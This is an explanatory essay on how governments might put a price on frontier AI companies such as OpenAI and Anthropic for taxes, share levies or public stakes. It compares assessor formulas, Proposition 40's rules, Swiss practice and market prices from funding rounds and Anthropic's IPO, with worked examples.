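# Putting a price on frontier AI companies for public taxes and stakes

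## Public claims on AI companies and where a price comes in

A public claim on a company is any right of the public to part of that company's value. It can be a tax, a block of shares or a right to later payments. Frontier AI companies build the most capable general AI models, and during 2026 politicians, campaigners and some of these companies proposed public claims on them. The usual examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both are American, and most of the debate is in the United States.

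Many of the proposals require a figure for what a company is worth, but nobody has a good one. OpenAI raised money in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. By July, observers expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to go public at over $1 trillion, according to Cousins (2026) in *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*. Yet Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, cites internal OpenAI projections of $44 billion in losses between 2023 and 2029. Two careful buyers could reach prices several times apart from these facts, and a tax office would have no better information.

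### Why people want a claim

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, argues that the public should get part of the proceeds from AI, partly because of where AI came from. In the findings that open his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, he calls AI a public resource that draws its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", meaning the books, code, journalism and conversations used to build the models. He says a few owners took that material without permission or payment.

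His other reason is control. A public commission would vote the shares "to block decisions that hurt the American people", according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office. He wants stock for this reason, since a tax on profits would bring no votes. Such a tax would also bring in little money while many of the companies are losing money. In a floor speech in the Congressional Record, he called the stock "far more valuable" than the profits.

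In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a version that would give the public money but no veto. Its "public wealth fund" would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Semafor's *Inside Altman's pitch on government AI stake* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had in mind a cross between the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays Alaskans a yearly dividend out of the state's oil wealth, and Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that a 2025 tax law created. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that taxes on "relevant companies" could finance long-term income support if AI permanently cuts the demand for labor.

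President Trump gave reporters a simpler reason, that if Americans profit from AI, "they're going to like it better", which the companies would also welcome. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that a stake could improve OpenAI's relations with an administration that had just asked it to delay a model.

Critics raise different objections. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the Sanders plan nationalization and warned of a fusion between corporations and government. Cousins reports the common economic objection that a 50 percent tax would discourage investment. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that ownership would give the government an incentive to make sure the companies never fail. Sanders's bill would ban using the fund's money to rescue an AI company. But voters would receive yearly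 checks from the fund, and Congress could still be moved to find rescue money elsewhere, so Kimball's concern mostly remains.

Lichtenberg's jibe that a stake in such unprofitable companies is "a bailout in a blazer" works better against purchases than against a tax in shares, as he more or less concedes. Taxpayers hand over nothing under the Sanders plan, and LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* presents this as an advantage over the stakes the Trump administration has bought. But Sanders's office goes too far when it promises that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if values fell. A fund that owns half of a company bears half of any fall in its value, even if the public paid nothing for the shares.

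### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

Sanders introduced his bill, S. 4825, on 18 June 2026, and it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee the same day. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 lists one sponsor and no later action (*American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, 2026). Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it doesn't pass before that Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

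The bill would impose a one-time levy of half the equity of companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. It counts data centers, chips and advanced robotics as AI, as well as large models, so it reaches far beyond the frontier AI companies. The office's estimate of a $7 trillion fund only makes sense under this broad definition, because it implies that the companies covered are worth about $14 trillion in total. OpenAI, at its March valuation, would be about 6 percent of that.

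On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company and had suggested that other American AI companies do the same. Reuters could not verify the report at the time. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the conversations as very preliminary. OpenAI would donate the shares, according to The Next Web (2026), so the government would spend no cash. Four days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that OpenAI's main rival had not discussed a stake with the White House. No agreement on the OpenAI proposal appears to have followed in the five months since.

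Proposition 40, a California ballot measure, would have imposed a one-time tax on the wealth of the state's billionaires and set its own rules for pricing shares in private companies. It is relevant to AI companies because founders hold most of their wealth in shares. Voters rejected it in November 2026, according to a CBS News projection, after a campaign that broke California's spending records for a tax measure.

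Smaller schemes include a House bill by Representative Greg Casar and colleagues that would tax AI companies on revenue or on tokens, the small units of text that models process, to pay for jobs if AI causes mass unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Gwynne Shotwell, the second in command at SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, made a private gift of $325 million in stock to Trump Accounts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Trump cheers Gwynne Shotwell*). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated in June that the administration already held stakes in roughly 20 companies, including the chipmaker Intel.

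### When somebody has to name a price

A one-time cash tax on value needs a price immediately, since the tax is a percentage of it. A tax on billionaires also needs the price to determine who owes it, because whether a founder is a billionaire may depend on the disputed value of unlisted shares. An annual tax needs a new valuation every year, which is more work, although a later assessment can partly make up for an earlier mistake. In a negotiated purchase, the two sides must agree on a price at signing, and an error transfers value between taxpayers and existing shareholders.

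A levy in kind, under which the company pays the tax in its own shares instead of cash, avoids this problem. A 5 percent levy, for example, takes 5 percent of the shares whether the company is worth $100 billion or $1 trillion. The Sanders bill also needs no price to decide which companies owe the levy, because its threshold is based on receipts. OpenAI's reported gift would not require a price either. Tom's Hardware calculated that 5 percent was worth about $42.6 billion at the March valuation, but the shares could be transferred without anyone agreeing on that figure.

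A price may still be needed later, however. Sanders's fund would pay out 5 percent of its average market value each year. Where shares have no market price, the Treasury would have to use the latest transaction, an appraisal or some other reasonable method. At the estimated value of $7 trillion, the payout would be $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each of some 340 million Americans. If the Treasury's figure were twice the true value, the levy would not change, but the fund would be trying to pay out 10 percent of its real value every year.

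A tax on gains at sale is charged only after a buyer has paid for the stake, so it can use the sale price. Taxes on tokens or revenue don't require a valuation of the company.

| Public claim | Example | When it needs a price |
|---|---|---|
| One-time cash tax on value | Proposition 40 | At once |
| Annual tax on value | A yearly wealth tax | Every year |
| Negotiated purchase of shares | The federal stake in Intel | At signing |
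| Levy in kind | The Sanders bill | Not at collection; possibly at payout or sale |
| Gift of shares | OpenAI's reported 5 percent | Not at transfer; possibly at payout or sale |
| Tax on gains at sale | Capital gains tax | Only at the sale |
| Tax on tokens or revenue | The Casar bill | Never |

### What "the price" means

Tax law usually aims at fair market value, the price that a willing, informed buyer and seller would agree on if neither were forced to trade. When a company's shares aren't regularly traded, that price has to be estimated for a sale that hasn't happened. An imaginary company with 100 shares shows how much the estimates can differ.

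A company's founders and staff hold 90 shares, and an investor has just bought 10 newly issued shares at $10 each. The post-money valuation is the price of the newest share multiplied by the total number of shares, so $10 × 100 = $1,000. Headlines report this kind of number after a funding round, and it is calculated as if every share carried the same rights.

Usually they don't. A share class is a group of shares with its own rights to votes, dividends or repayment. The founders hold "common" shares and the investor holds "preferred" shares. If somebody buys the whole company, the investor may either take back the original $100 before anyone else is paid or share equally with everybody, whichever pays more. Suppose the company has two equally likely futures.

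- Somebody buys it for $1,400. The investor shares equally, and every share receives $14.
- Somebody buys it for $60. The investor's right to the first $100 swallows all of it, so a preferred share receives $6 and a common share nothing.

A preferred share is then worth (14 + 6) ÷ 2 = $10 on average, which is what the investor paid. A common share is worth (14 + 0) ÷ 2 = $7. All 100 shares together are worth 10 × $10 + 90 × $7 = $730. The post-money valuation is 37 percent higher than that, even though nobody has lied or made a mistake.

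The same arithmetic makes "a 5 percent stake" ambiguous, since five common shares are worth $35 here and five preferred shares are worth $50. The Sanders bill avoids this problem by taking shares of every class in proportion. A levy that took only common shares would have to put a price on the difference between the classes, or it would raise less than its stated percentage suggests.

A valuation discount is a reduction that an owner claims because a holding is hard to sell or carries no control. Suppose one founder owns 40 of the common shares and faces a 5 percent wealth tax. At the post-money price of $10 a share, the holding is worth $400 and the tax is $20. At $7 a share, the holding is worth $280 and the tax is $14. If the founder's appraiser takes 30 percent off the $280 because 40 shares aren't enough to decide a vote and there is no market for them, the holding falls to $196 and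 the tax to $9.80.

The discount in that last step can be legitimate. Fair market value is what a real buyer would pay, and a real buyer might well pay less for 40 shares that the other 60 can outvote. But when every owner takes such a discount, the holdings add up to less than one buyer would pay for the whole company, and part of its value is not counted in anyone's holding for tax purposes.

### Two tests for any method

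An official, an appraiser or a formula in the law can set a company's value. The value can also come from a price at which shares changed hands. Or the owner can declare it, under a rule that discourages understatement by letting someone buy at the declared figure. The government can avoid most of the pricing by taking shares or waiting for a sale.

Whichever valuation method a government chooses, one test is whether anyone can manipulate the result. The founder with 40 shares has good reason to look for an appraiser who favors the 30 percent figure. A company that knows the tax will follow its last funding round can change the round's timing or terms. A government that sets values itself can favor its friends. Ideally the rule would be incentive compatible, meaning that telling the truth is each party's best choice, but it is not obvious that such a rule exists for companies like these.

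The other test is whether the method makes the state appear to vouch for the company. An endorsement effect is a change in what investors, customers or voters believe about a company because the state valued it or owns part of it. Ownership can also change what the state itself wants. Axios noted that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a vested interest when it decided whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other. A levy paid in shares leaves the owner little valuation to dispute, but it makes the government a shareholder for years. A cash tax can keep the government out of the company, but it gives the founder a reason to look for an appraiser who will value the company low.

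## The case for assessors and formulas

Tax offices already value private companies without waiting for a sale. Switzerland taxes personal wealth every year, and the Canton of St. Gallen's tax office sets a new value each 31 December for the unlisted shares of local companies. It works mainly from accounts the companies already file, according to its guidance, *Wertpapiere ohne Kurswert* (2025). Norway's wealth tax starts at about €150,000 of net wealth, so in practice officials need a value for every company in the country (Skar, Traini and colleagues, *Designing Net Wealth Taxes*, 2025).

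Defenders of assessor-based valuation like that an assessor can value a company without a buyer, and must give reasons and hear objections. The St. Gallen office sends each company its valuation, the company's managers check it, and the office corrects any mistakes they find. A shareholder who still disagrees can contest the figure in their own tax assessment. By contrast, an investor who buys shares at an $852 billion valuation doesn't have to justify that price to anyone, and no office hears appeals against it.

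The most detailed recent defence is *Expert Report on the California 2026 Billionaire Tax* (Galle, Gamage and colleagues, 2026). The law professors Brian Galle, David Gamage and Darien Shanske and the economist Emmanuel Saez helped draft Proposition 40, California's failed tax on billionaires, and they argue that valuing the wealth is a smaller job than it sounds. *Forbes* counted 213 billionaires in California and estimated that 72 percent of their wealth was in listed shares, which have a price every day. Large private companies usually have outside investors, so assessors can work from a record of transactions. With so few taxpayers, the state could audit each one carefully. The drafters therefore assumed that avoidance and evasion would reduce revenue by only 10 percent.

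The case for using assessors is stronger for AI companies than for billionaires. Britain's Wealth Tax Commission, a group of academics and lawyers, concluded in 2021 that the problem with valuing assets for a wealth tax is the number of valuations, since tax offices already value private companies for other taxes. A tax on frontier AI companies would need perhaps a dozen valuations, so a government could give each one a team of specialists and several months. That would deal with the cost, but the specialists might still disagree by hundreds of billions of dollars.

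Even Gabriel Zucman, the economist who proposed a global minimum tax on billionaires in a 2024 report for the G20, listed measuring wealth among the main challenges. Skar and colleagues cite his estimate that almost half of the world's billionaires' wealth is in unlisted companies.

### Valuing a company that loses money

The three standard ways to appraise a private company are to add up its assets, value its income, and compare it with similar companies that have a price. Most appraisals use more than one.

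The asset approach values a company as what it owns minus what it owes. The figures come from the company's accounts, so the valuation is cheap and fairly easy to check. But accounts treat research differently from buildings. Suppose one company spends $10 billion on data centers and another spends $10 billion training a model. The first has an asset on its books, while the second has mostly an expense, even if the model is worth more. *The Proposed California Billionaire Wealth Tax Produces Inequities and Adverse Incentives*, by Ball and Sutherland, accounting professors at Chicago and MIT, makes this point about research in general. An appraiser would find cash, chips and perhaps buildings on a frontier AI company's books, but very little for the trained models, the staff or the brand.

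The income approach values a company by what it earns. In the simplest version, the appraiser divides a normal year's profit by the yearly return that investors demand, so $10 million of profit at a 10 percent return makes the company worth $100 million. OpenAI's internal projections showed years of losses, so there is no normal year to use. The appraiser has to forecast instead, and small disagreements about future profits or the right return can change the value greatly. Suppose a company breaks even for ten years and then earns $100 billion a year forever. At a 10 percent return, those profits are worth $1,000 billion in ten years' time, and $1,000 billion ÷ 1.1¹⁰ = $386 billion today. At 15 percent, a reasonable figure for something this risky, they are worth only $165 billion today. If the eventual profit is $200 billion a year, the two values are $771 billion and $330 billion. Two competent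 appraisers could therefore differ by a factor of nearly five, and nobody could tell from the facts available in 2026 which of them was right.

To value a company using comparable ones, an appraiser finds similar businesses that have a known price, calculates a ratio such as price to yearly sales, and applies it to the company. This works for hotels, but there are very few frontier AI companies, and the big listed firms that build such models, such as Google's parent Alphabet, make most of their money elsewhere. The closest comparison for OpenAI is Anthropic's latest funding round, and vice versa. An appraiser who uses it is still relying on a market price, but a competitor's, so if investors are overpaying for the whole industry, the appraisal will be too high as well.

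A formula in the law avoids these disputes by fixing the inputs in advance. The usual formulas use net assets, past profits or both, because a tax office can check those but not a forecast. If a company's value lies almost entirely in future profits, such a formula leaves out most of what a buyer would pay for.

### The rules in Proposition 40

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the net worth of Californians with more than $1.1 billion, and a lower rate on those with between $1 billion and $1.1 billion. The full wording is in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*. Voters rejected the measure, but the health workers' union behind it plans to try again in 2028, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Its rules are worth going through for that reason, and because few American proposals are as detailed.

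The basic standard was fair market value on 31 December 2026, which for a publicly traded asset meant the trading price. An asset counted as publicly traded if it was on a secondary market with frequently updated prices, or on an online platform that regularly matches buyers and sellers. Shares in a large unlisted AI company could perhaps have qualified, if enough of them were changing hands.

For any other business, the starting point was a formula:

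value of the holding = ownership percentage × (book value + 7.5 × average yearly book profit)

The average covered three years where the figures existed, and a negative average counted as zero. Book value normally means assets minus debts, but the drafters' explanation describes it as the sum of all assets, which would be much higher for a company with heavy borrowing. Four other rules could change the result.

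- The value of the business could not be lower than the valuation in any funding round or other sale of equity within two years of the valuation date.
- The law presumed that an owner's percentage of the business was at least as high as their percentage of the votes.
- Nobody could claim a valuation discount that took a holding below its proportional share of the whole.
- Either the taxpayer or the state could replace the formula or the voting presumption with a certified appraisal, but only by showing with "clear and convincing evidence" that the presumed figure was substantially wrong. American courts treat this as a good deal more than "probably". A taxpayer needed the same standard of proof to get below the funding-round floor.

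The state's Franchise Tax Board would have examined every return and had ten years to send a revised bill. Owners could have appealed to the Office of Tax Appeals, an independent tribunal, and the board could have sought a new trial in court if it disagreed with the tribunal's decision.

The drafters had reasons for most of this. Galle and colleagues admit that the formula "will not work well" for a successful start-up without profits, so they added the funding-round floor. The ban on discounts is meant to prevent cases like that of the founder with 40 common shares, whose appraiser cut the value of the holding from $280 to $196. Under Proposition 40, the holding would have stayed at $280, and the values of all the holdings in a company would have added up to the value of the whole company.

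Stout, a valuation firm, sees a possible contradiction in a rule that required appraisers to find fair market value, which allows for such discounts, and then leave the discounts out. The rule makes more sense as a decision to tax each owner on a share of the company's total value, regardless of what that owner's shares would sell for on their own. Voters could reasonably want that, even though it isn't the same as taxing fair market value.

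### A worked example

Suppose a private AI company has $100 billion of book value, has lost money in each of the past three years, and raised money a few months ago at an $852 billion valuation. For simplicity, assume its shares trade too rarely to count as publicly traded.

The average profit is negative, so it counts as zero. The formula gives $100 billion + 7.5 × $0 = $100 billion. The funding round then raises the value to $852 billion. The formula doesn't affect the final figure, which would be the same if the book value were $10 billion or $500 billion. The assessor's valuation is therefore a market price, taken from a round whose terms the company negotiated for its own purposes. The main issue in the case for market-based valuation is how far such prices can be trusted.

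A founder might own 3 percent of the company's equity but hold 20 percent of the votes through a share class with extra voting rights. The stake is worth 3 percent of $852 billion, or $25.6 billion, and a 5 percent tax on it is $1.28 billion. The voting presumption, however, treats the founder as owning 20 percent of the company, or $170.4 billion. The tax is then $8.5 billion, a third of what the stake is worth.

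The effective rate is 5 percent multiplied by the ratio of the founder's share of the votes to their share of the equity. Here that ratio is 20 to 3, so the rate is about 33 percent. A founder whose share of the votes was more than twenty times their share of the equity would owe more than the stake was worth. The presumed holdings can also add up to more than 100 percent of the company. In this example, the other shareholders own 97 percent of the equity and the founder is presumed to own 20 percent, for a total of 117 percent.

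The founder could fight this with an appraisal. The articles of incorporation and the share register would show the 3 percent, and a figure almost seven times too high surely counts as a substantial overstatement. The remaining dispute would be over how much extra the votes are worth. If an appraiser added a 10 percent premium for them, the tax would rise by about $128 million, far less than the $7.2 billion difference between the two bills.

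### The dispute over voting shares

The voting presumption became the most famous clause in the measure. In *The Proposed California Wealth Tax Is Far Higher than 5 Percent*, written for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposed the tax, Jared Walczak applied the presumption to the founders of listed companies. Mark Zuckerberg owns 13.6 percent of Meta and controls 61 percent of the votes, so Walczak estimated that he would owe $48 billion on a stake worth $215 billion. Tony Xu of DoorDash, with 2.6 percent of the equity and 57.6 percent of the votes, would have owed $2.62 billion on shares worth $2.41 billion, although Walczak thought Xu would almost certainly get that overturned.

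The drafters called this a misreading and "false" in a memo, as reported in TaxProf Blog's *Expert Report on Valuation of Controlling Shares of Publicly Traded Companies* (2026). Their longer report argues that the presumption was for businesses that, unlike Meta and Alphabet, aren't publicly traded, and that they aimed it at family companies that use trusts to separate control from ownership. Anyone who thought the formula too high could use an appraisal instead.

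Walczak replied in *Yes, the California Wealth Tax Could Tax Voting Interests* that the measure exempted publicly traded *assets*, and that a founder's special shares don't trade, because they turn into ordinary shares and lose their extra votes when sold. He accepted that the drafters never intended to tax votes and that the tax board might well have read the text their way. But a ballot measure's wording can't be corrected in committee the way a bill's can.

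Walczak has the stronger argument about the wording. The drafters call the formula "optional", but under the text an owner can avoid it only by meeting the clear-and-convincing standard. The drafters are more convincing about the likely result, because the tax board had room to treat the special shares as having a readily ascertainable value, and a court would have been reluctant to uphold a tax larger than the asset.

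None of this helps the founder of an unlisted AI company much, because the drafters' main defence is that the presumption spares listed companies. The presumption would have applied to a founder whose company hadn't listed by 31 December 2026, unless its shares traded enough to count as public. The founder could have avoided it with an appraisal. So the clause that caused an uproar over Google and Meta would probably have mattered more for unlisted companies, which hardly came up in the argument.

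Some of Walczak's other complaints apply better than others to frontier AI companies. He objects that counting losses as zero overvalues struggling businesses, but accumulated losses do reduce book value, and in the example the zero makes no difference because the floor overrides the formula. His complaint about old funding rounds is stronger, because if the company in the example fell to $300 billion by the end of the year, the founder would have to prove the fall to a demanding standard or pay tax on $852 billion. He also points out that new investors often get preferred terms, which caused the 37 percent overstatement in the 100-share company.

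He also worries about penalties. An owner who understated the tax by enough would have owed an extra 20 or 40 percent of the shortfall, and the appraiser would have owed 2 or 4 percent of it. In his example, the appraiser values a business at $5 billion, the board decides on $6 billion, and the appraiser personally owes $1 million. (The shortfall in this example is exactly 20 percent of the tax shown, and the penalty required more than 20 percent, so the gap would have to be slightly wider.) He concludes that appraisers would inflate their valuations to be safe, and they might. He also claims that the measure had no tolerance for honest disagreement, but the text offered some protection, because a shortfall didn't count toward the penalty if the owner had disclosed the relevant facts and had a reasonable basis for the position taken.

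The Hoover Institution's *PROP 40*, another critical analysis, predicted sustained litigation from taxpayers who could afford to contest every audit. That prediction is hard to dispute, given the sums involved. How far owners have succeeded in changing assessed values is a separate question with its own evidence. Proposition 40 also let some owners of hard-to-sell assets defer payment, which belongs with the case for waiting.

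### The Swiss formula

Galle and colleagues say that Switzerland has used their method successfully for decades. The Swiss formula is close to California's, with one large difference. Tax offices work out an earnings value, which is average profit divided by a capitalization rate, the yearly return that an investor would want. They count the earnings value twice and net assets once, then divide by three:

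company value = (2 × earnings value + net assets) ÷ 3

The federal tax administration publishes a single rate for all companies each year, which combines a risk-free interest rate with a premium for unlisted shares that partly reflects how hard they are to sell. The rate was 9.5 percent for 2021 and 8.75 percent for 2024, according to the accounting firms KPMG (2022) and RSM respectively. This drop alone raised every earnings value by almost 9 percent.

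A company with $10 million of average profit and $20 million of net assets has an earnings value of $114.3 million at the 2024 rate of 8.75 percent. Its Swiss value is (2 × $114.3 million + $20 million) ÷ 3 = $82.9 million. California's formula gives $20 million + 7.5 × $10 million = $95 million. At the 2024 rate, the Swiss method amounts to about 7.6 times profit plus a third of net assets. California's formula gives profit almost the same weight but counts all of the net assets.

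Swiss offices can also be stricter than an American founder might expect. Officials in the canton of Basel-Landschaft disregard private contracts that limit the sale of shares. In an example from KPMG, two people each own half of a company and have agreed to sell only at net asset value, so neither could get more than 500,000 francs. The company's formula value is 2 million francs, so each has to declare 1 million. St. Gallen gives every qualifying minority shareholder a 30 percent discount, which is more generous than California's approach and simpler than an appraiser's.

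The formula doesn't match prices very well. Skar and colleagues tested versions of the Norwegian, Danish and Swiss methods against the sale prices of more than 10,000 Norwegian companies, all sold whole between 2018 and 2021. None of the methods was reliable. Norway's, which uses net assets alone, set many values too low. The Danish and Swiss methods, which add past earnings, set fewer values too low but more too high. This is about the best evidence there is on valuation formulas, and it comes from companies with ordinary businesses and accounts. A company with no profits and most of its value in research is harder to value than nearly any in that sample.

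When Swiss officials have a believable price, they prefer it to the formula. In St. Gallen, a sale between independent parties sets the value for three years unless the business changes substantially. In practice, this applies only if at least 10 percent of the shares change hands within a year. In California, any sale of equity, however small, could set the minimum value.

The Swiss and Californian approaches differ most on start-ups. Zurich used to tax founders on the price of their latest funding round, and the lawyer Thomas Rihm recounts that founders and their backers complained until the canton eased the practice. St. Gallen now lets a start-up apply to have its funding rounds disregarded for its first seven years, reasoning that investors are paying for the company's future prospects. From the eighth year, the canton decides case by case.

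If the funding round is left out, the Swiss formula values the company in the example at a third of its net assets, or $33 billion. A tax office that treated it as a young company would more likely use net assets alone, which gives $100 billion. The founder's tax bill would depend far more on the choice of rule than on what an assessor found in the accounts.

| Rule | Value of the company | Value of the founder's 3 percent |
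|---|---|---|
| Swiss practice, funding round disregarded | $33 billion to $100 billion | $1 billion to $3 billion |
| Proposition 40, formula alone | $100 billion | $3 billion |
| Proposition 40, with the funding-round floor | $852 billion | $25.6 billion |
| Proposition 40, with the floor and the voting presumption | $852 billion | $170.4 billion |

Anthropic, founded in 2021, would still be young enough in 2026 to apply for the St. Gallen treatment. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and its for-profit arm in 2019, so the office would have to decide whether the $852 billion reflected what the company was worth at the time or what investors expected it to become.

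## The case for market prices

Even when assessors have a formula, they often end up using a sale price instead. Proposition 40's formula valued the company in the example at $100 billion, but the $852 billion valuation from its latest funding round then replaced that figure. Swiss tax offices also prefer the price from a believable sale to their own formula. Supporters of market-based valuation would skip the formula and value a company directly from a price at which its shares changed hands.

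The main argument for market prices is that buyers lose money when they are wrong. An investor who pays twice what a company is worth loses half the investment, while an appraiser who makes the same mistake loses some reputation at most. This argument is less convincing for private companies, because most of the big buyers are fund managers who invest other people's money. Still, a manager who badly overpays will find it harder to raise the next fund.

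Buyers also know different things. One may run a business that spends heavily on Claude, while another follows the cost of chips. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices combine scattered knowledge that no central official could collect. An investor who learns something good about a company buys its shares and pushes the price up, so others benefit from the information without finding it themselves.

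With a market price, the state also doesn't have to form its own opinion of a company's value. An official who copies down a closing price can't favor the president's friends or punish his critics, and the owner has little to appeal against. Two competent appraisers could value the imaginary company with distant profits almost five times apart, which leaves a lot of room for political influence.

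### Five kinds of price

How strong these arguments are depends on where the price comes from. A tax office's options, roughly from worst to best, are a funding round, an employee tender, a secondary trade, an initial public offering and daily trading on an exchange.

In a funding round, a company sells new shares to investors it has chosen. These investors often see private accounts and bargain hard, so they may know far more than a tax office would. But outsiders can't check the price they agree on. PitchBook (2026), a company that sells data on private markets, estimated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May required gross margins of 40 to 50 percent and yearly revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. PitchBook estimated that a margin below 35 percent would reduce the fair value by 70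 to 81 percent. Anthropic had not yet published its margin, so PitchBook had to estimate it from data on computing. A funding round also sets a price for only the newest class of shares on one date.

In an employee tender, the company arranges for staff to sell some of their shares to outside buyers. Staff usually hold common shares, so a tender could in principle show what those shares are worth, which a funding round doesn't. But the company normally picks the buyers and the price. OpenAI planned a tender at the $852 billion valuation from its March round. Harrison Rolfes's PitchBook analyst note *OpenAI* (2026) calls private valuations "administered prices", since nobody has to find enough buyers at $852 billion to sell the whole company.

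A secondary trade is a sale of shares by an existing shareholder, often through a broker or an online marketplace. The company doesn't set the price, which is an improvement. But many private companies can block transfers, so buyers often buy a stake in a vehicle that holds the shares, and they may never see any accounts. A guest column in The Information argued that part of the price of SpaceX, OpenAI and similar companies was a scarcity premium, which would disappear once everyone could buy the shares. That hasn't happened to Anthropic, whose shares rose after listing, but it may happen to companies with less eager buyers.

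In an initial public offering, or IPO, a company sells shares to the public for the first time. It has to publish a prospectus with its accounts, and its banks collect orders from investors before it sets a price. Anthropic first guided investors to between $70 and $78 a share for 825 million shares. Demand was strong enough that it sold 980 million at $83, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic 2026). But the company and its banks still choose the offer price, and they can get it wrong. The next day, the shares opened at $111.50, 34 percent above the offer price.

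Daily trading is the best of the five because thousands of people with access to the same financial statements buy and sell all day, and investors who think the price is too high can bet against it. But the closing price is what someone paid for a small number of shares. Buying the whole company could cost much more, because owners ask for extra to give up control, and selling every share at once would bring in less.

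Investors can't buy control of Anthropic on the exchange. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and no right to any money. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds that share. A trust elects most of the board. The public price therefore leaves out whatever those powers are worth to the people who hold them.

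### Anthropic from February to December

In 2026, investors valued Anthropic very differently across two funding rounds, an IPO and the two weeks of trading that followed. The table shows what a 5 percent cash levy on the whole company would have raised on each date.

| Date in 2026 | Price used | Company value | 5 percent levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Funding round | $380 billion | $19 billion |
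| 28 May | Funding round | $965 billion | $48 billion |
| 18 November | Offer price, $83 | $1.5 trillion | $75 billion |
| 19 November | First close, $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | $87.5 billion |
| 20 November | Close, $88.91 | $1.6 trillion | $80 billion |
| Week of 23 November | Lowest trade, $73.85 | $1.33 trillion | $66 billion |
| 30 November | Close, $106.45 | $1.92 trillion | $96 billion |
| 3 December | Close, about $121 | $2.18 trillion | $109 billion |

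The first day's figures come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and the later low and recovery from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). During trading on 3 December the shares reached $122.14, which valued the company at nearly $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) reported that they closed that day at a record, up 8.3 percent, which works out to about $121. The company values after 19 November are the share price multiplied by roughly 18 billion shares, the number the press used for the first day.

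The levy in December would have been more than five times the levy in February. Part of the difference is real growth. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, against $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025, and the prospectus gave investors far more information than they had in February. But the share price also rose by almost two thirds between its lowest trade in late November and 3 December, and it is harder to believe that the company's underlying value rose that much. AiSeek linked the rebound, which followed a wider fall in technology shares, to a debate about Anthropic's growth and spending and about proposals to slow some AI development. A government that taxed on one day in late November would have collected around $40 billion less than one that waited about a week.

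Some of the rise is also new money. Anthropic's value goes up by a dollar whenever an investor pays it a dollar for new shares, even if opinions of the business haven't improved. It raised $65 billion in May. The IPO later brought in about $91.6 billion, and seven business partners paid another $26 billion for non-voting shares at the same price, according to Anthropic (2026). So about $118 billion of the $535 billion increase between May and the offering was new cash from investors.

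The price per share leaves this out. The May investors paid $589.01 a share, according to the share marketplace Forge. The share counts before and after imply a later ten-for-one split, so that price was about $58.90 in today's shares. The offer price of $83 was 41 percent higher, while the company's value was 55 percent higher.

Cash is the easy part of Anthropic to value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, gives the company's estimate that it would keep about $117 billion from the share sales after fees. Together that is almost $250 billion, or about a sixth of the company's value at the offer price, and investors were guessing about the rest.

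### Which shares to count

Even a daily share price doesn't settle what a company is worth, because someone has to choose how many shares to multiply it by. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a market value of $1.27 trillion at $96.00 a share, a little after noon on the first day of trading. The press reported $1.75 trillion at a slightly higher price. Google's page also listed 7.58 billion shares, worth only $728 billion at $96 each. That count presumably covers only the listed class of shares.

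Most of the confusion over market value is about shares that don't exist yet. Staff at AI companies hold options, which let them buy shares later at a fixed price, and restricted stock units, which turn into shares if they stay long enough. Anthropic's filing lists about 13.1 billion shares outstanding after the offering but no valuation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) multiplied that count by the top of the range and got $1.02 trillion. Adding options and restricted stock raised the figure to $1.24 trillion. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* (2026) also counted other securities that could turn into shares and reached $1.4 trillion at the same price.

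For a tax, leaving out the options ignores real claims on the company, but counting each one as a whole share goes too far. When a share trades at $83, an option to buy it for $20 is worth closer to $63 than to $83, though it can be worth somewhat more than $63 because the holder can wait. Funding rounds normally count options in full, so $965 billion should be compared with $1.5 trillion and not with Google's figure. If a law used the term "market value" without specifying which shares to count, a 5 percent levy on the first day's price could come to anywhere from $63 billion to $86 billion, even if everyone agreed on the $96.

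### OpenAI and SpaceX

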